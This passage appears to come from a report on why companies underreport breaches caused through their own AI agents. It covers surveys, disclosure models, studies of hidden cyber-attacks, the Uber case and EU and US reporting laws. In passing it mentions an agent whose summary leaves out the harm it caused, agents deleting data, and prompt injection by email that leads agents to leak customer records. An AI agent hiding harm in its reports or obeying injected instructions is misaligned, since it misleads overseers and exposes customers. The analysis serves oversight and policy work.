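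VikingCloud, which sells security services, surveyed 200 people at director level or above in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. According to *Nearly 80% of Cybersecurity Leaders Fear They Could Be the Target*, 48% had not reported a "material" cybersecurity incident to their executives or board in the past year, and 86% of those had left more than one unreported. The question covered every kind of security incident, whether or not it involved AI.

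A board that never hears of a breach cannot decide to disclose it, so failures to tell the board could explain much of the underreporting outside the company. But a security team may be able to notify a regulator without involving the board. Scott Kimpel, a lawyer at Hunton Andrews Kurth, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies' response plans require staff to inform the top executives only in very limited circumstances. Some of the 48% may have been following such a plan. Kimpel also objected that VikingCloud had not defined a material incident and had covered only a handful of industries (healthcare, retail, hospitality, food service and travel).

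VikingCloud told Cybersecurity Dive that 43% of the respondents were top executives. It is unclear what "not reporting to executive leadership" means when the respondent is part of that leadership. Such respondents may have meant that they did not tell the board, or they may have answered on behalf of the security team.

The 48% also fits poorly with another result from the same survey, in which 59% said their company had suffered at least one successful attack. Of the 200 respondents, 118 reported a successful attack and 96 said they had kept a material incident from their leadership. If every material incident was a successful attack, 81% of the attacked companies had a security leader who hid one, which seems implausibly high. Respondents may have counted employees' mistakes or failed attacks as material incidents, or understood the questions differently.

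Two VikingCloud publications misstate this result. *Outpaced and Underprepared* describes the 48% of leaders as 48% of companies, and recommends hiring a managed security provider, a service VikingCloud sells. *Cyber Risk Escalates as 48% of Breaches Go Unreported* (2025) repeats a trade publication's headline that presents the figure as a share of breaches. The share of breaches that go unreported could be much lower than 48%. If 100 leaders each dealt with ten incidents, and 48 of them each left two unreported, then 96 of the 1,000 incidents, or 9.6%, would be unreported.

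VikingCloud published two other figures that people could mistake for measurements of the same thing. In *The 2025 Cyber Threat Landscape Report* (2025), 71% of leaders admit that they "might not disclose a breach", which is hypothetical. A year earlier, VikingCloud found that 40% of cyber teams had not reported an incident for fear of losing their jobs. That survey asked about one motive and had nearly 170 respondents, including managers below director level. The difference between 40% and 48% is therefore not a trend, and neither is the difference between HiddenLayer's figures.

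These surveys could also underestimate how many breaches go unreported, because some people will not admit to a stranger that they concealed a breach, particularly if doing so was illegal, and nobody can disclose a breach they never noticed. The surveys are decent evidence that many security managers have kept at least one incident from someone, but they cannot be used to estimate a value for the reporting step, which was 30% in the invented example. Estimating it would require asking each company how many breaches through its own agents it had found in the past year, and how many of those it had reported to a regulator, to the people affected and to the vendor.

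### Counting too much

The public can also overestimate how many breaches agents have caused, most often because people count demonstrations. Of Wang and colleagues' 199 eligible incidents, 127 involved no real-world harm, so a headline about 199 agent incidents would overstate the known harm almost threefold.

A count of articles can include the same incident several times. Someone who searches by keyword can easily mistake a vendor's research post, a news story about it and an entry in an incident database for three events. Almost a fifth of the candidates that Kumar and colleagues first collected were duplicates.

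Reports also get details wrong. Mistakes like those in the 76 records that Wang and colleagues corrected can badly distort an estimate of how much data agents have destroyed, but they affect the number of incidents much less. Removing the nine records that were unconfirmed or conflicted with their sources would shrink the list of 253 by less than 4%. Excluding incidents whose cause is disputed, such as the one involving Amazon's Kiro, could remove a few more.

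Overcounting does not cancel out underreporting, because people can check the reported incidents and remove the false ones, but they have no entries to check for the missing breaches. Suppose that in the invented example a newspaper adds 50 research demonstrations to the 30 public breaches and reports 80 incidents. A vendor could fairly complain that the newspaper had inflated the known harm, but the newspaper would still have missed 970 of the 1,000 breaches.

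## Why a company may choose not to disclose

Suppose the insurer has found the 5,000 records in its log of outgoing mail. It can tell its customers and the regulator, or it can quietly narrow the agent's permissions and hope that nobody outside ever learns of the breach. The argument for staying silent has three premises:

1. Disclosure has a certain cost now.
2. Silence has an uncertain cost later, because the company pays only if somebody exposes the breach.
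3. Outsiders cannot tell a silent company with a breach from a company without one.

If all of this is true, companies sometimes lose less by staying silent, and some breaches stay hidden. The law often requires disclosure, but in this argument legal penalties are just one of the consequences of getting caught. Researchers have tested the premises mainly on hacking and data theft at companies listed on US stock exchanges. Nobody seems to have tested them on breaches through a company's own AI agent, so most conclusions about agents are inferences from ordinary breaches.

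### A model of withheld bad news

If investors knew that a company was withholding news, they would assume the worst, so the company would gain nothing by hiding news that was only fairly bad. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) proposes two theories of why managers withhold information anyway. In one, investors do not know whether the manager has any news, so they cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding something or nothing has happened.

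Suppose a company is worth 100 without a breach and 80 with one. Breaches occur in 20% of companies, and all of those companies stay silent. Investors can't tell the companies apart, so they value each at the average:

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 80 = 96.$$

If a company discloses its breach, its price falls from 96 to 80. If it stays silent, its price remains at 96, which is 16 more than it is worth. This comes at the expense of companies without a breach, which are worth 100 but are also priced at 96.

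Dye assumed that investors could not discover withheld news by themselves. To allow for discovery, let $p$ be the probability that somebody exposes the silent company, and let $F$ be the extra penalty for having hidden the breach, such as a fine or lost trust. The company then expects to lose $p(16 + F)$ by staying silent, so disclosing pays only when

$$p(16 + F) > 16.$$

With $F = 10$, $p$ must exceed 16/26, or about 62%.

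A company has more reason to stay silent when other companies disclose their breaches. If every other company with a breach disclosed it, investors would value a silent company at 100. Disclosing would then cost 20, so a company would disclose only if $p$, the chance of exposure, exceeded 20/30, or about 67%. If $p$ is between 62% and 67%, some companies will disclose and others will not, even though they all face the same costs.

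Breaches also differ in severity. Suppose 10% of companies have a minor breach and are worth 98, while another 10% have a severe one and are worth 62. The average is still 96. If nobody can expose the breaches, a company with a minor breach gains by disclosing it, because investors then know the company is worth 98. A company with a severe breach stays silent. The model therefore predicts that companies will disclose minor breaches and hide severe ones.

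Disclosure itself can also cost money, a case the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. If letters to customers and lawsuits cost the company with the minor breach 5, it ends up at 93 if it discloses and 96 if it stays silent, so it hides the breach too. Verrecchia's analysis suits breaches better than Dye's, because the announcement of a breach may drive customers away, whereas Dye wrote about news that moves a company's share price without changing its future earnings.

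Many companies that use agents are not publicly traded. A similar argument may apply to them, with customers in place of investors, but the numbers would be even harder to estimate.

### Did companies hide their worst attacks?

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) tests the prediction that companies hide severe breaches and disclose mild ones. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015 and records who made each attack public. It counts an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. The table shows how share prices changed relative to the market, starting one trading day before the attack became public.

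| How the attack became public | Attacks | Up to 3 trading days after | Up to 30 trading days after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company withheld it and an outsider discovered it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider discovered it and the company called it immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the share price falls after withheld attacks were large enough to distinguish from chance. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies withhold the more damaging attacks. An index of severity averaged 4.92 out of 10 for withheld attacks and 4.32 for disclosed ones, which also supports this conclusion, although the evidence is statistically weaker.

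They also estimate how suspicious investors must be before a manager discloses. In Dye's model, a manager who stays silent loses the investors' suspicion $q$ multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack. At the point where disclosing and hiding are equally good, this equals the damage of the worst attack that companies still disclose. If disclosed damage is spread evenly between zero and that worst case, the worst case is twice the average:

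$$q = \frac{2 \times 0.72}{3.56} \approx 40\%.$$

Managers would then disclose only if investors already thought there was a 40% chance that the company was hiding an attack. The 62% in the example is instead the chance that somebody exposes the company. The 40% estimate is rough. It falls to 20% without the assumption about even spread and rises to 69% with the companies' own damage figures instead of share prices.

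A bigger problem is that hidden attacks enter the data only if an outsider discovers them, and outsiders are probably more likely to notice severe attacks. The hidden attacks in the data could therefore look worse than the disclosed ones even if companies hid mild and severe attacks equally often. Amir and colleagues correct for differences in discovery between industries, but not for the effect of severity on discovery within an industry.

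The result also depends on treating the 86 "immaterial" attacks separately, although outsiders discovered those too. Together, the 133 attacks in the last two rows led to an average fall of about 0.3% in the first days and 0.6% after 30 trading days, almost the same as for the disclosed attacks. There is a good reason to separate the immaterial attacks, since companies had no duty to tell investors about them. But the companies themselves classified them as immaterial, after outsiders had found them. The study is good evidence that companies sometimes hid serious attacks for weeks, but weaker evidence that they hid serious attacks more often than mild ones.

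### The cost of disclosing

Stock prices have changed little after disclosed attacks, which casts some doubt on the idea that disclosure is expensive. *The Effect of Ransomware Disclosure on Stock Prices* (Biedova, 2025) likewise found no general fall in the days after companies disclosed attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

Mishra, of the corporate governance adviser ISS STOXX, studied 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 that each affected at least 10,000 people. The companies' shares performed about the same as the market on the first trading day after disclosure but trailed it by almost 5% after a year. All of these companies had disclosed their breaches, so the comparison can't separate the effect of disclosing from the effect of the breach. Poorly run companies may also have more breaches and worse returns. ISS sells cyber risk scores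 for companies, so it benefits if investors take that risk seriously.

Customers may care less about breaches than companies fear. In 2014 thieves stole 56 million card numbers from the US home improvement chain Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) used one bank's debit card data to follow sales at 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks. It compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles, where angry customers could switch more easily, with 114 that did not. It found no fall in sales at the stores near a Lowe's.

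Home Depot may still have lost sales because of the breach. The margin of error includes a relative fall in sales of about 16%, although the more precise count of visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study would also miss any drop in customers that affected all Home Depot stores equally. Hydari and colleagues mention an earlier study of another retailer, where customers spent less in the breached sales channel, though some switched to the company's other channel.

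Companies can also limit the loss of market value from disclosure by announcing a breach on a busy news day. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022) covers US announcements from 2008 to 2018. Companies announced about 4% more breaches on days when they could expect somewhat more competing news than usual. The median loss of market value was $347 million on a day with an average amount of news and $85 million on a busier one. This pattern of timing was stronger for severe breaches and for those with internal causes. A mistake by a company's own AI agent is an internal cause, so companies may well time those announcements in the same way, but the study predates such agents.

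Another explanation for small price changes is that some investors already know about the breach before it is announced. In *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025) tracked offers to sell companies' stolen data on hidden websites. For 81 disclosed breaches with a clear burst of such offers, the burst began an average of 29 weeks before the announcement. Share prices fell by 5.25% relative to the market in the five weeks after the burst began, but by only 0.75% in the five weeks after the announcement, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, most of the loss comes from the breach itself, and a company cannot avoid that loss by staying silent.

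Lawsuits are a more certain cost. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of their research, Amir and colleagues write that lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. They think litigation is probably the true reason companies stay silent, though companies usually say the attack was immaterial. But in the researchers' data, high-tech companies, which they assume face more lawsuits, made up 22% of the disclosed cases and only 9% of the withheld ones. This may be because companies that expect lawsuits fear the consequences of concealment even more, or because high-tech companies are better at finding attacks and repairing the damage.

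### The chance of exposure

In the model, disclosure pays only if exposure is fairly likely. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of security incidents become public. That figure includes incidents that companies announced themselves, so the average chance of exposure for a silent company would be at most 3%. At that level, the penalty in the example would have to satisfy

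$$0.03(16 + F) > 16, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F > 517.$$

That is more than five times the value of the whole company, so no realistic fine would make disclosure pay.

The average is misleading for a serious breach, though, because most incidents are minor and people have little reason to look for them. When a breach has thousands of victims, more people might notice it or talk about it. Amir and colleagues also found that an average of 14 financial analysts followed the companies that disclosed breaches, compared with 10 for those that withheld them. This fits the idea that managers hide less when more people are watching.

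Outsiders can sometimes identify companies that have not disclosed a breach. Brau and colleagues looked for companies on the New York Stock Exchange with an unusual burst of dark-web offers and no disclosed breach within a year. They found 245 such "shadow breaches", compared with 215 disclosed breaches in their data. Share prices fell by 3.53% relative to the market in the five weeks after a shadow breach began. Ransomware attackers often name their victims themselves. CIO Dive (2026) reports that the security company BlackFog counted 264 disclosed attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and 2,160 undisclosed ones, which it found largely through criminals' leak sites.

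Some shadow breaches may not be real, because sellers on the dark web also advertise old or invented data. Brau and colleagues cannot tell whether a silent company was hiding a breach, considered it immaterial or had not noticed it. Companies whose annual reports mentioned monitoring for cyber threats were about 28 percentage points more likely to have disclosed a breach, so some of the silent companies may not have known about theirs. Two of the five researchers work for Cyber Intelligence House, the company that collects and sells the dark-web data.

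Monitoring the dark web for stolen data would catch only some breaches caused by AI agents. Criminals who steal customer records by emailing malicious instructions to an agent may offer the records for sale there, but nothing reaches the dark web when an agent deletes a database or sends a file to the wrong customer.

The evidence on the penalty for hiding a breach is mixed. Among 38 companies that published a damage figure, Amir and colleagues found that shares fell about 2.3 percentage points further after a withheld attack than the damage alone would explain. The effect disappeared when they used differences in state disclosure rules to separate concealment from other causes, but the results of that second analysis were too erratic to settle the matter. Shares seem to fall further the longer a company has known about an attack before it is exposed. They fell by 4.83% if the company had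 known for more than two weeks before an outsider discovered the attack, compared with 1.30% for shorter delays, but these groups contained only 30 and 17 cases.

Fines for failing to report an incident can be small for a large company. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed in 2024 to pay $10 million, a tiny fraction of its value, over such failures.

### Managers' own reasons

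The people who decide whether to report a breach may have interests that conflict with the company's. A security manager who approved the agent's broad permissions could lose their job if the company reports the breach. If the manager stays silent and someone exposes the breach three years later, they may have left the company by then.

Cybersecurity Dive reports on a VikingCloud survey that asked security leaders about incidents not disclosed to the board or top executives. The main reasons for not disclosing them were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or drew a regulator's attention (44%) and fear of a punitive response from leadership (40%). Unlike reputational harm, which affects the whole company, a punitive response falls mostly on the security staff.

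Top executives have their own interest in withholding attacks, because much of their pay is often in shares. Amir and colleagues found that companies whose executives held more stock relative to their salaries had withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at the other companies. That difference alone could be due to chance, but the attacks the first group withheld also tended to be more severe than the ones they disclosed. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that managers traded on withheld attacks before the news came out, and did so less where state law clearly required companies to report them.

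In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) found signs that some managers disclose a breach but lie about when they learned of it. Notification deadlines often run from the day of discovery, so claiming a later date gives managers more time. Across 250 disclosed incidents from 2010 to 2021, insiders' share sales rose sharply in the ten days before the reported discovery date, then returned to normal. About 24% of the incidents had such extra sales, which averaged around $1 million and spared the sellers a later loss of 4.8%.

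Nobody can observe the true discovery date, and some of the shares may have been sold for other reasons. But similar companies without an incident did not show the same rise in sales, and suspicious dates were more common when the incident was severe or the company faced a deadline. Companies with suspicious dates also described their repairs in more detail when they disclosed. Some may have used the extra time to fix the problem, which is a better reason for delay than selling shares.

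Companies can take a long time to disclose a breach even when they don't give a false date. Brau and colleagues followed 30 listed companies that lost data in the same breach of MOVEit, a file transfer service. The first disclosed it four to five months later, and the largest group took more than a year. A company reading the news during that time would have badly underestimated how many others had the same problem.

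Some managers may also withhold other bad news so that it does not come out alongside a breach. *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) found that sudden crashes in share prices became more likely after US states adopted laws requiring companies to disclose breaches, and suggests this as the reason. The crashes are only indirect evidence of what managers withheld.

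People also dislike losses that are certain. In the example with a penalty of 10, disclosure means a certain loss of 16. If the chance of exposure is 70%, silence means a larger average loss of about 18 (70% of 26), but a manager may still prefer it because it leaves a 30% chance of losing nothing. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* also names loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, as a possible cause of cover-ups.

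### Lawyers and privilege

After a serious breach, a company's lawyers often hire the outside investigators. US law generally protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice from disclosure in court, along with many documents the company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If either protection covers the investigators' report, customers who sue the company usually cannot obtain it.

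Privilege protects the report but not the facts in it, so the insurer could not use it to avoid telling a regulator that 5,000 records had left the company. But lawyers have a reason to restrict who reads the report, because sharing it widely can weaken the protection. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report by the security company Mandiant on a 2019 breach. The bank had not shown that it commissioned such a report only because it expected lawsuits. After such a ruling, a cautious lawyer might ask investigators to write less down and might keep the report from the company's own engineers.

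The missing details could be particularly useful to others when a breach happens through an agent. The platform vendor needs the text of the malicious email and the sequence of tool calls to fix the product for its other customers, and a short notice that "an unauthorised party obtained customer data" contains neither. Privilege is unlikely to cover records that the company keeps in the normal course of business, so the insurer could give the vendor the original email and logs without the investigators' conclusions. But for the same reason, a company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to keep detailed logs of its agents.

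A company can properly seek legal advice after a breach, and its lawyer may well advise it to disclose. The effect of privilege on the disclosure of agent breaches is a prediction based on how privilege works, and no one has measured it.

### The Uber case

In 2016 two hackers broke into data that Uber stored on Amazon's servers. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, treated the attack as a "bug bounty", a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's data security. The Department of Justice said Sullivan worked to hide the breach from the FTC and took steps to keep the hackers from being caught.

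In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. Business Law Today (2025) reports that the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025), Sullivan argued on appeal that to convict him of obstruction for withholding information, the government had to prove he had a duty to disclose it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA V. SULLIVAN* (2025) and later declined to rehear the case.

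The Uber case weakens the argument for staying silent because the penalty fell on a person. A $50,000 fine would mean little to a company of Uber's size, but a criminal conviction matters a great deal to the manager who decides whether to disclose. A security manager who expects to leave before anyone finds out is also less safe if prosecutors can bring charges years later.

Sullivan's conviction does not mean that keeping a breach private is always a crime. He hid a crime by hackers while a federal agency was asking about Uber's security. If the insurer's agent deleted customer files by mistake, the charge of concealing a felony would not apply, because no hacker would have committed one. The manager could still be charged with obstruction for misleading an agency that was investigating. The case is also weak evidence of how often concealment fails, because successful concealments never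 reach a court.

### What changes when an agent is involved

A company that has told investors that AI agents will cut its costs has an extra reason not to disclose an agent's mistake. Suppose that $10 of every $100 investors pay for the company reflects savings they expect from agents. If they halve that expectation after learning that an agent caused a breach, the company loses $5 of that $100, in addition to any loss from disclosing the breach itself. It can avoid the extra loss by reporting the breach without mentioning the agent, as the insurer would by writing to customers about "an email error".

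An AI agent's role in a breach may be easier to keep secret than the breach itself. Customers may notice that strangers have their data, but they can't see which program sent it. Something similar has happened with ransomware. ProPublica reported that some companies feared that acknowledging a ransomware attack would alarm investors. It also quoted a person who had long known that one incident was ransomware and thought the company had never told anyone that it was.

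There is little direct evidence that companies leave out agents for this reason. Amazon attributed the Kiro incident to user error, which fits the motive because Amazon sells Kiro and would not want customers to fear it. But Amazon may also have believed its explanation, and a company that sells an agent has more at stake than one that only uses it. HiddenLayer's surveys don't settle the question, since they mostly concerned breaches that didn't involve agents.

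Fear of copycat attacks is a more respectable motive. Brau and colleagues note that regulators and companies worry that detailed disclosures will show criminals how to repeat a successful attack. The worry seems reasonable for prompt injection, since the same text might work against every company that uses the same product. Researchers twice attacked Agentforce through a contact form, so a published method can remain useful to attackers even after the vendor has blocked the original attack. This risk is a reason to withhold the malicious text until the vendor has a fix, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak, but not to hide the breach from the people whose data leaked. It hardly applies to an agent's own mistakes, which involve no attack to copy.

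A company may also not know what happened. Wang and colleagues' replications showed that agents don't fail every time, so an engineer who reruns a failed task once may see it succeed and attribute the failure to chance or a colleague's mistake. The agent's summary may also leave out the harm. Uncertainty is a good reason to delay a public explanation of the cause, but the company can still report that data is missing while it investigates. A company with something to hide may avoid finding out the cause so that it can keep delaying the explanation.

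Employees make an undisclosed breach more likely to become public. Reporters learned of the Kiro and Meta incidents from insiders and internal documents, not from a hacker or stolen data for sale. But both companies are large and attract many journalists, and a breach at a regional insurer would probably get less attention. Secrecy also failed in both cases, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

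### Reasons to disclose

The best-documented benefit of reporting a breach involving an agent is practical help. Replit announced changes to its product within days of Jason Lemkin's public complaint, and Alexey Grigorev got his data back because he asked AWS for help. Grigorev published his account later, when it could help only other engineers.

These examples come from people who had lost their own working systems and urgently needed to ask for help. A company that has leaked customers' records may have less to gain from disclosing the breach. It can usually fix the agent's permissions without outside help, and nobody can retrieve the records from an attacker.

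Disclosure may also protect trust, but the evidence is thin and comes from ordinary attacks. Amir and colleagues found that investors did not punish companies for disclosing late if the companies came forward themselves. Shares rose by 0.46% relative to the market after 20 disclosures that came at least two weeks late and fell by 0.90% after the other 123, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that has already waited too long may still do better by coming forward than by waiting for someone else to reveal the breach. Regulators can also reward companies that come forward, since under the GDPR they must consider how they learned of a violation when they set a fine.

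The low estimates of how many incidents become public suggest that companies that hide one often aren't found out. Andy Lunsford, who runs the cybersecurity company BreachRx, told Cybersecurity Dive that for such companies "the other shoe will eventually drop", with greater liability for the company and its executives. His warning is more convincing for a breach with many victims or witnesses, especially if the company has already given a regulator or its customers a false account.

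Much of the benefit of disclosure goes to the insurer's customers and to other companies, while the insurer faces the lawsuits and bad publicity. It could reduce that risk by telling only the platform vendor, in confidence. That would help other companies that use the product, but the 5,000 customers would still not know that a stranger had their records.

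## What the law requires companies to report

An insurer in the European Union that told only its platform vendor about the 5,000 records would break the law. The GDPR would require it to notify the data protection authority, and probably the customers as well. Most reporting laws apply to incidents that affect data or services, whether an agent, an employee or a hacker caused them. The table lists the main reporting duties as of late 2026.

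| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Data protection authority | Not normally |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Breach likely to pose a high risk to people | Without undue delay | People affected | Not normally |
| NIS2 (EU, important sectors) | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72 hours, final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Only if the authority decides so |
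| DORA (EU, finance) | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness, with later updates | Financial regulator | Not normally |
| Item 1.05 (US, listed companies) | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Yes |
| US state breach laws | Unauthorised acquisition of certain personal data, or in some states access to it | Often 30 to 60 days, or "without unreasonable delay" | Residents, often also the state attorney general | In some states |
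| CIRCIA (US, critical infrastructure), not yet in force | Qualifying cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Federal cybersecurity agency | No |

### European duties

The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the breach. According to the EDPB, that is when the company is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. For the insurer, this would be when an employee realises that the records have left the company, even if nobody has found the malicious email yet. The insurer can't delay its report until it understands what the agent did, because it can send the authority the details in stages.

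A company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Alston & Bird, a law firm that summarised the AEPD's guidance on agents, lists poor human oversight as a risk because it can make breaches hard to identify and discourage staff from escalating them. The EDPB expects companies to have ways of detecting breaches, so a company that doesn't look for them may still violate the GDPR, though a regulator would have to find out before it could act.

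Companies must also keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report. A vendor that processes personal data for a deployer must tell the deployer about any breach of that data without undue delay, however small the risk.

The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, even the maximum may be a weak deterrent. In the earlier example of a company worth 100, disclosure cost 16. If the company's turnover is also 100, the maximum fine is 2, and disclosing pays only if the chance of exposure exceeds

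$$\frac{16}{16 + 2} \approx 89\%.$$

Lost trust and other penalties would lower this figure.

The NIS2 directive covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Unlike the GDPR, NIS2 also covers incidents that don't involve personal data. If an agent deleted the software that controls a power company's grid, the company would have to report the incident.

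Financial companies, including most insurers, instead follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must report major incidents to their financial regulator and inform clients whose financial interests are affected. An incident can count as major if it involves malicious, unauthorised access to systems that may lead to data losses. An attacker who steers an agent by email without logging in does not clearly fit this description. However, an incident that affects critical services also counts as major if it crosses two other thresholds, such as those for data losses and reputational damage.

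In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The GDPR already uses that threshold for informing the people affected. Companies would therefore no longer have to report breaches of moderate risk to regulators, which may include many of an agent's smaller mistakes.

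The package would also let companies report an incident under several laws in one filing. LexBlog (2025), a network of legal blogs, describes a central platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency would set up for the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and other laws. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the platform to have limited impact because it would not cover all reporting duties. Regulators in different member states could still pursue a company over the same facts.

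Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the proposed GDPR changes were still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament on 20 August 2026 and that the 72-hour deadline remained binding. The member states are negotiating their own version, and a paper from the Council of the EU refers to a national entry point for reports.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* also mentions a common reporting template, and the EDPB consulted on a draft over the summer. If the final template included a field for whether an AI agent was involved, regulators could count such breaches without imposing a new duty to report.

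### US duties and the dispute over Item 1.05

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose material cybersecurity incidents within four business days under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. To prevent companies from putting off that decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay". The US attorney general can allow a later filing if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

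An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose a listed insurer makes $500 million a year in profit and spends $200 per affected customer on letters, lawyers and fraud monitoring. The breach of 5,000 records then costs $1 million, or 0.2% of annual profit, which is unlikely to be material by itself. But if the insurer also had to switch off agents that investors expected to save $50 million a year, the lost savings would equal 10% of profit and could be the main reason the breach was material.

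The SEC's 2023 rule covers an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or data. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that an accidental exposure can qualify even if nobody acted maliciously. A company may therefore have to disclose an incident caused by an AI agent's own mistake.

Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* notes that the SEC declined to exempt incidents on systems that a vendor runs. A company must disclose what it knows about such an incident but doesn't have to make inquiries outside its regular channels with the vendor. If only the vendor has the agent's full log, the company could lawfully file a report that doesn't explain why the agent failed.

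In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the securities industry's trade association and four banking associations ask the SEC to abolish Item 1.05, arguing that older rules already require companies to disclose material incidents. LexBlog summarises two further objections, that companies have to publish before they understand an incident and that investors can then sue them over incomplete statements.

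The second objection has some merit for agents, because tracing why an agent failed can take a long time. The claim that the older rules were adequate is weaker. Amir and colleagues studied attacks from 2010 to 2015, before Item 1.05 existed, and found that companies sometimes hid serious ones for weeks.

The associations also want to narrow the definition of an incident in a related rule on annual reports. The definition includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", and they object that nobody knows how similar or how close together these must be. The complaint is fair, but without the phrase, a company could more easily judge each of an agent's leaks separately. If the insurer's agent leaked one file a day for a year, the 365 leaks together might matter even though each was trivial.

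LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026) lists October 2026 as the SEC's target date for a proposal to "rationalize" disclosure. *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, by the law firm Hunton, lists cybersecurity as a possible topic. Companies must comply with Item 1.05 until a final rule takes effect, even if the SEC proposes to abolish it.

All 50 US states have their own breach laws. They typically apply when an unauthorised person acquires someone's name together with, for example, a social security number, bank login or medical information. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days, and its attorney general publishes sample notification letters from larger breaches. Most of these laws don't cover deleted data, because nobody has acquired it. Many also exempt employees or "agents" who obtain data in good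 faith for the company's purposes. Legislators used "agents" to mean people and firms acting for the company, not AI agents.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will add a federal reporting duty for companies in critical sectors. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had missed its deadline for the final rule by a year. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover less and to match other federal rules. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into making the rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*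 (2026).

Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies must report to CISA, though companies can report voluntarily. CISA's new form has questions about malicious software, hacking, deception of staff and insider threats. An agent that deletes a database by mistake doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

### Duties specific to AI

Laws specific to AI mostly apply to the companies that develop it. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. Under the Act, the provider is the company that places the whole system on the market, which for an agent may be the platform vendor. A provider that builds the system on its own general-purpose model reports to the European Commission's AI Office instead, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain.

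A serious incident means harm such as a death, serious damage to property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. A large leak of personal data might count as such a violation. The compromise of an agent is a serious incident only if it causes harm of this kind.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus deferred the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deferred chapter also sets out which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 may not be able to require much before those dates.

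That chapter includes the only AI-specific duty in this section that applies to an ordinary deployer. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. This could apply to an insurer that uses AI to set health insurance prices. An agent that answers claims emails is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act would not require the insurer to report its breach, even after 2027.

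The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet this duty, with deadlines ranging from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

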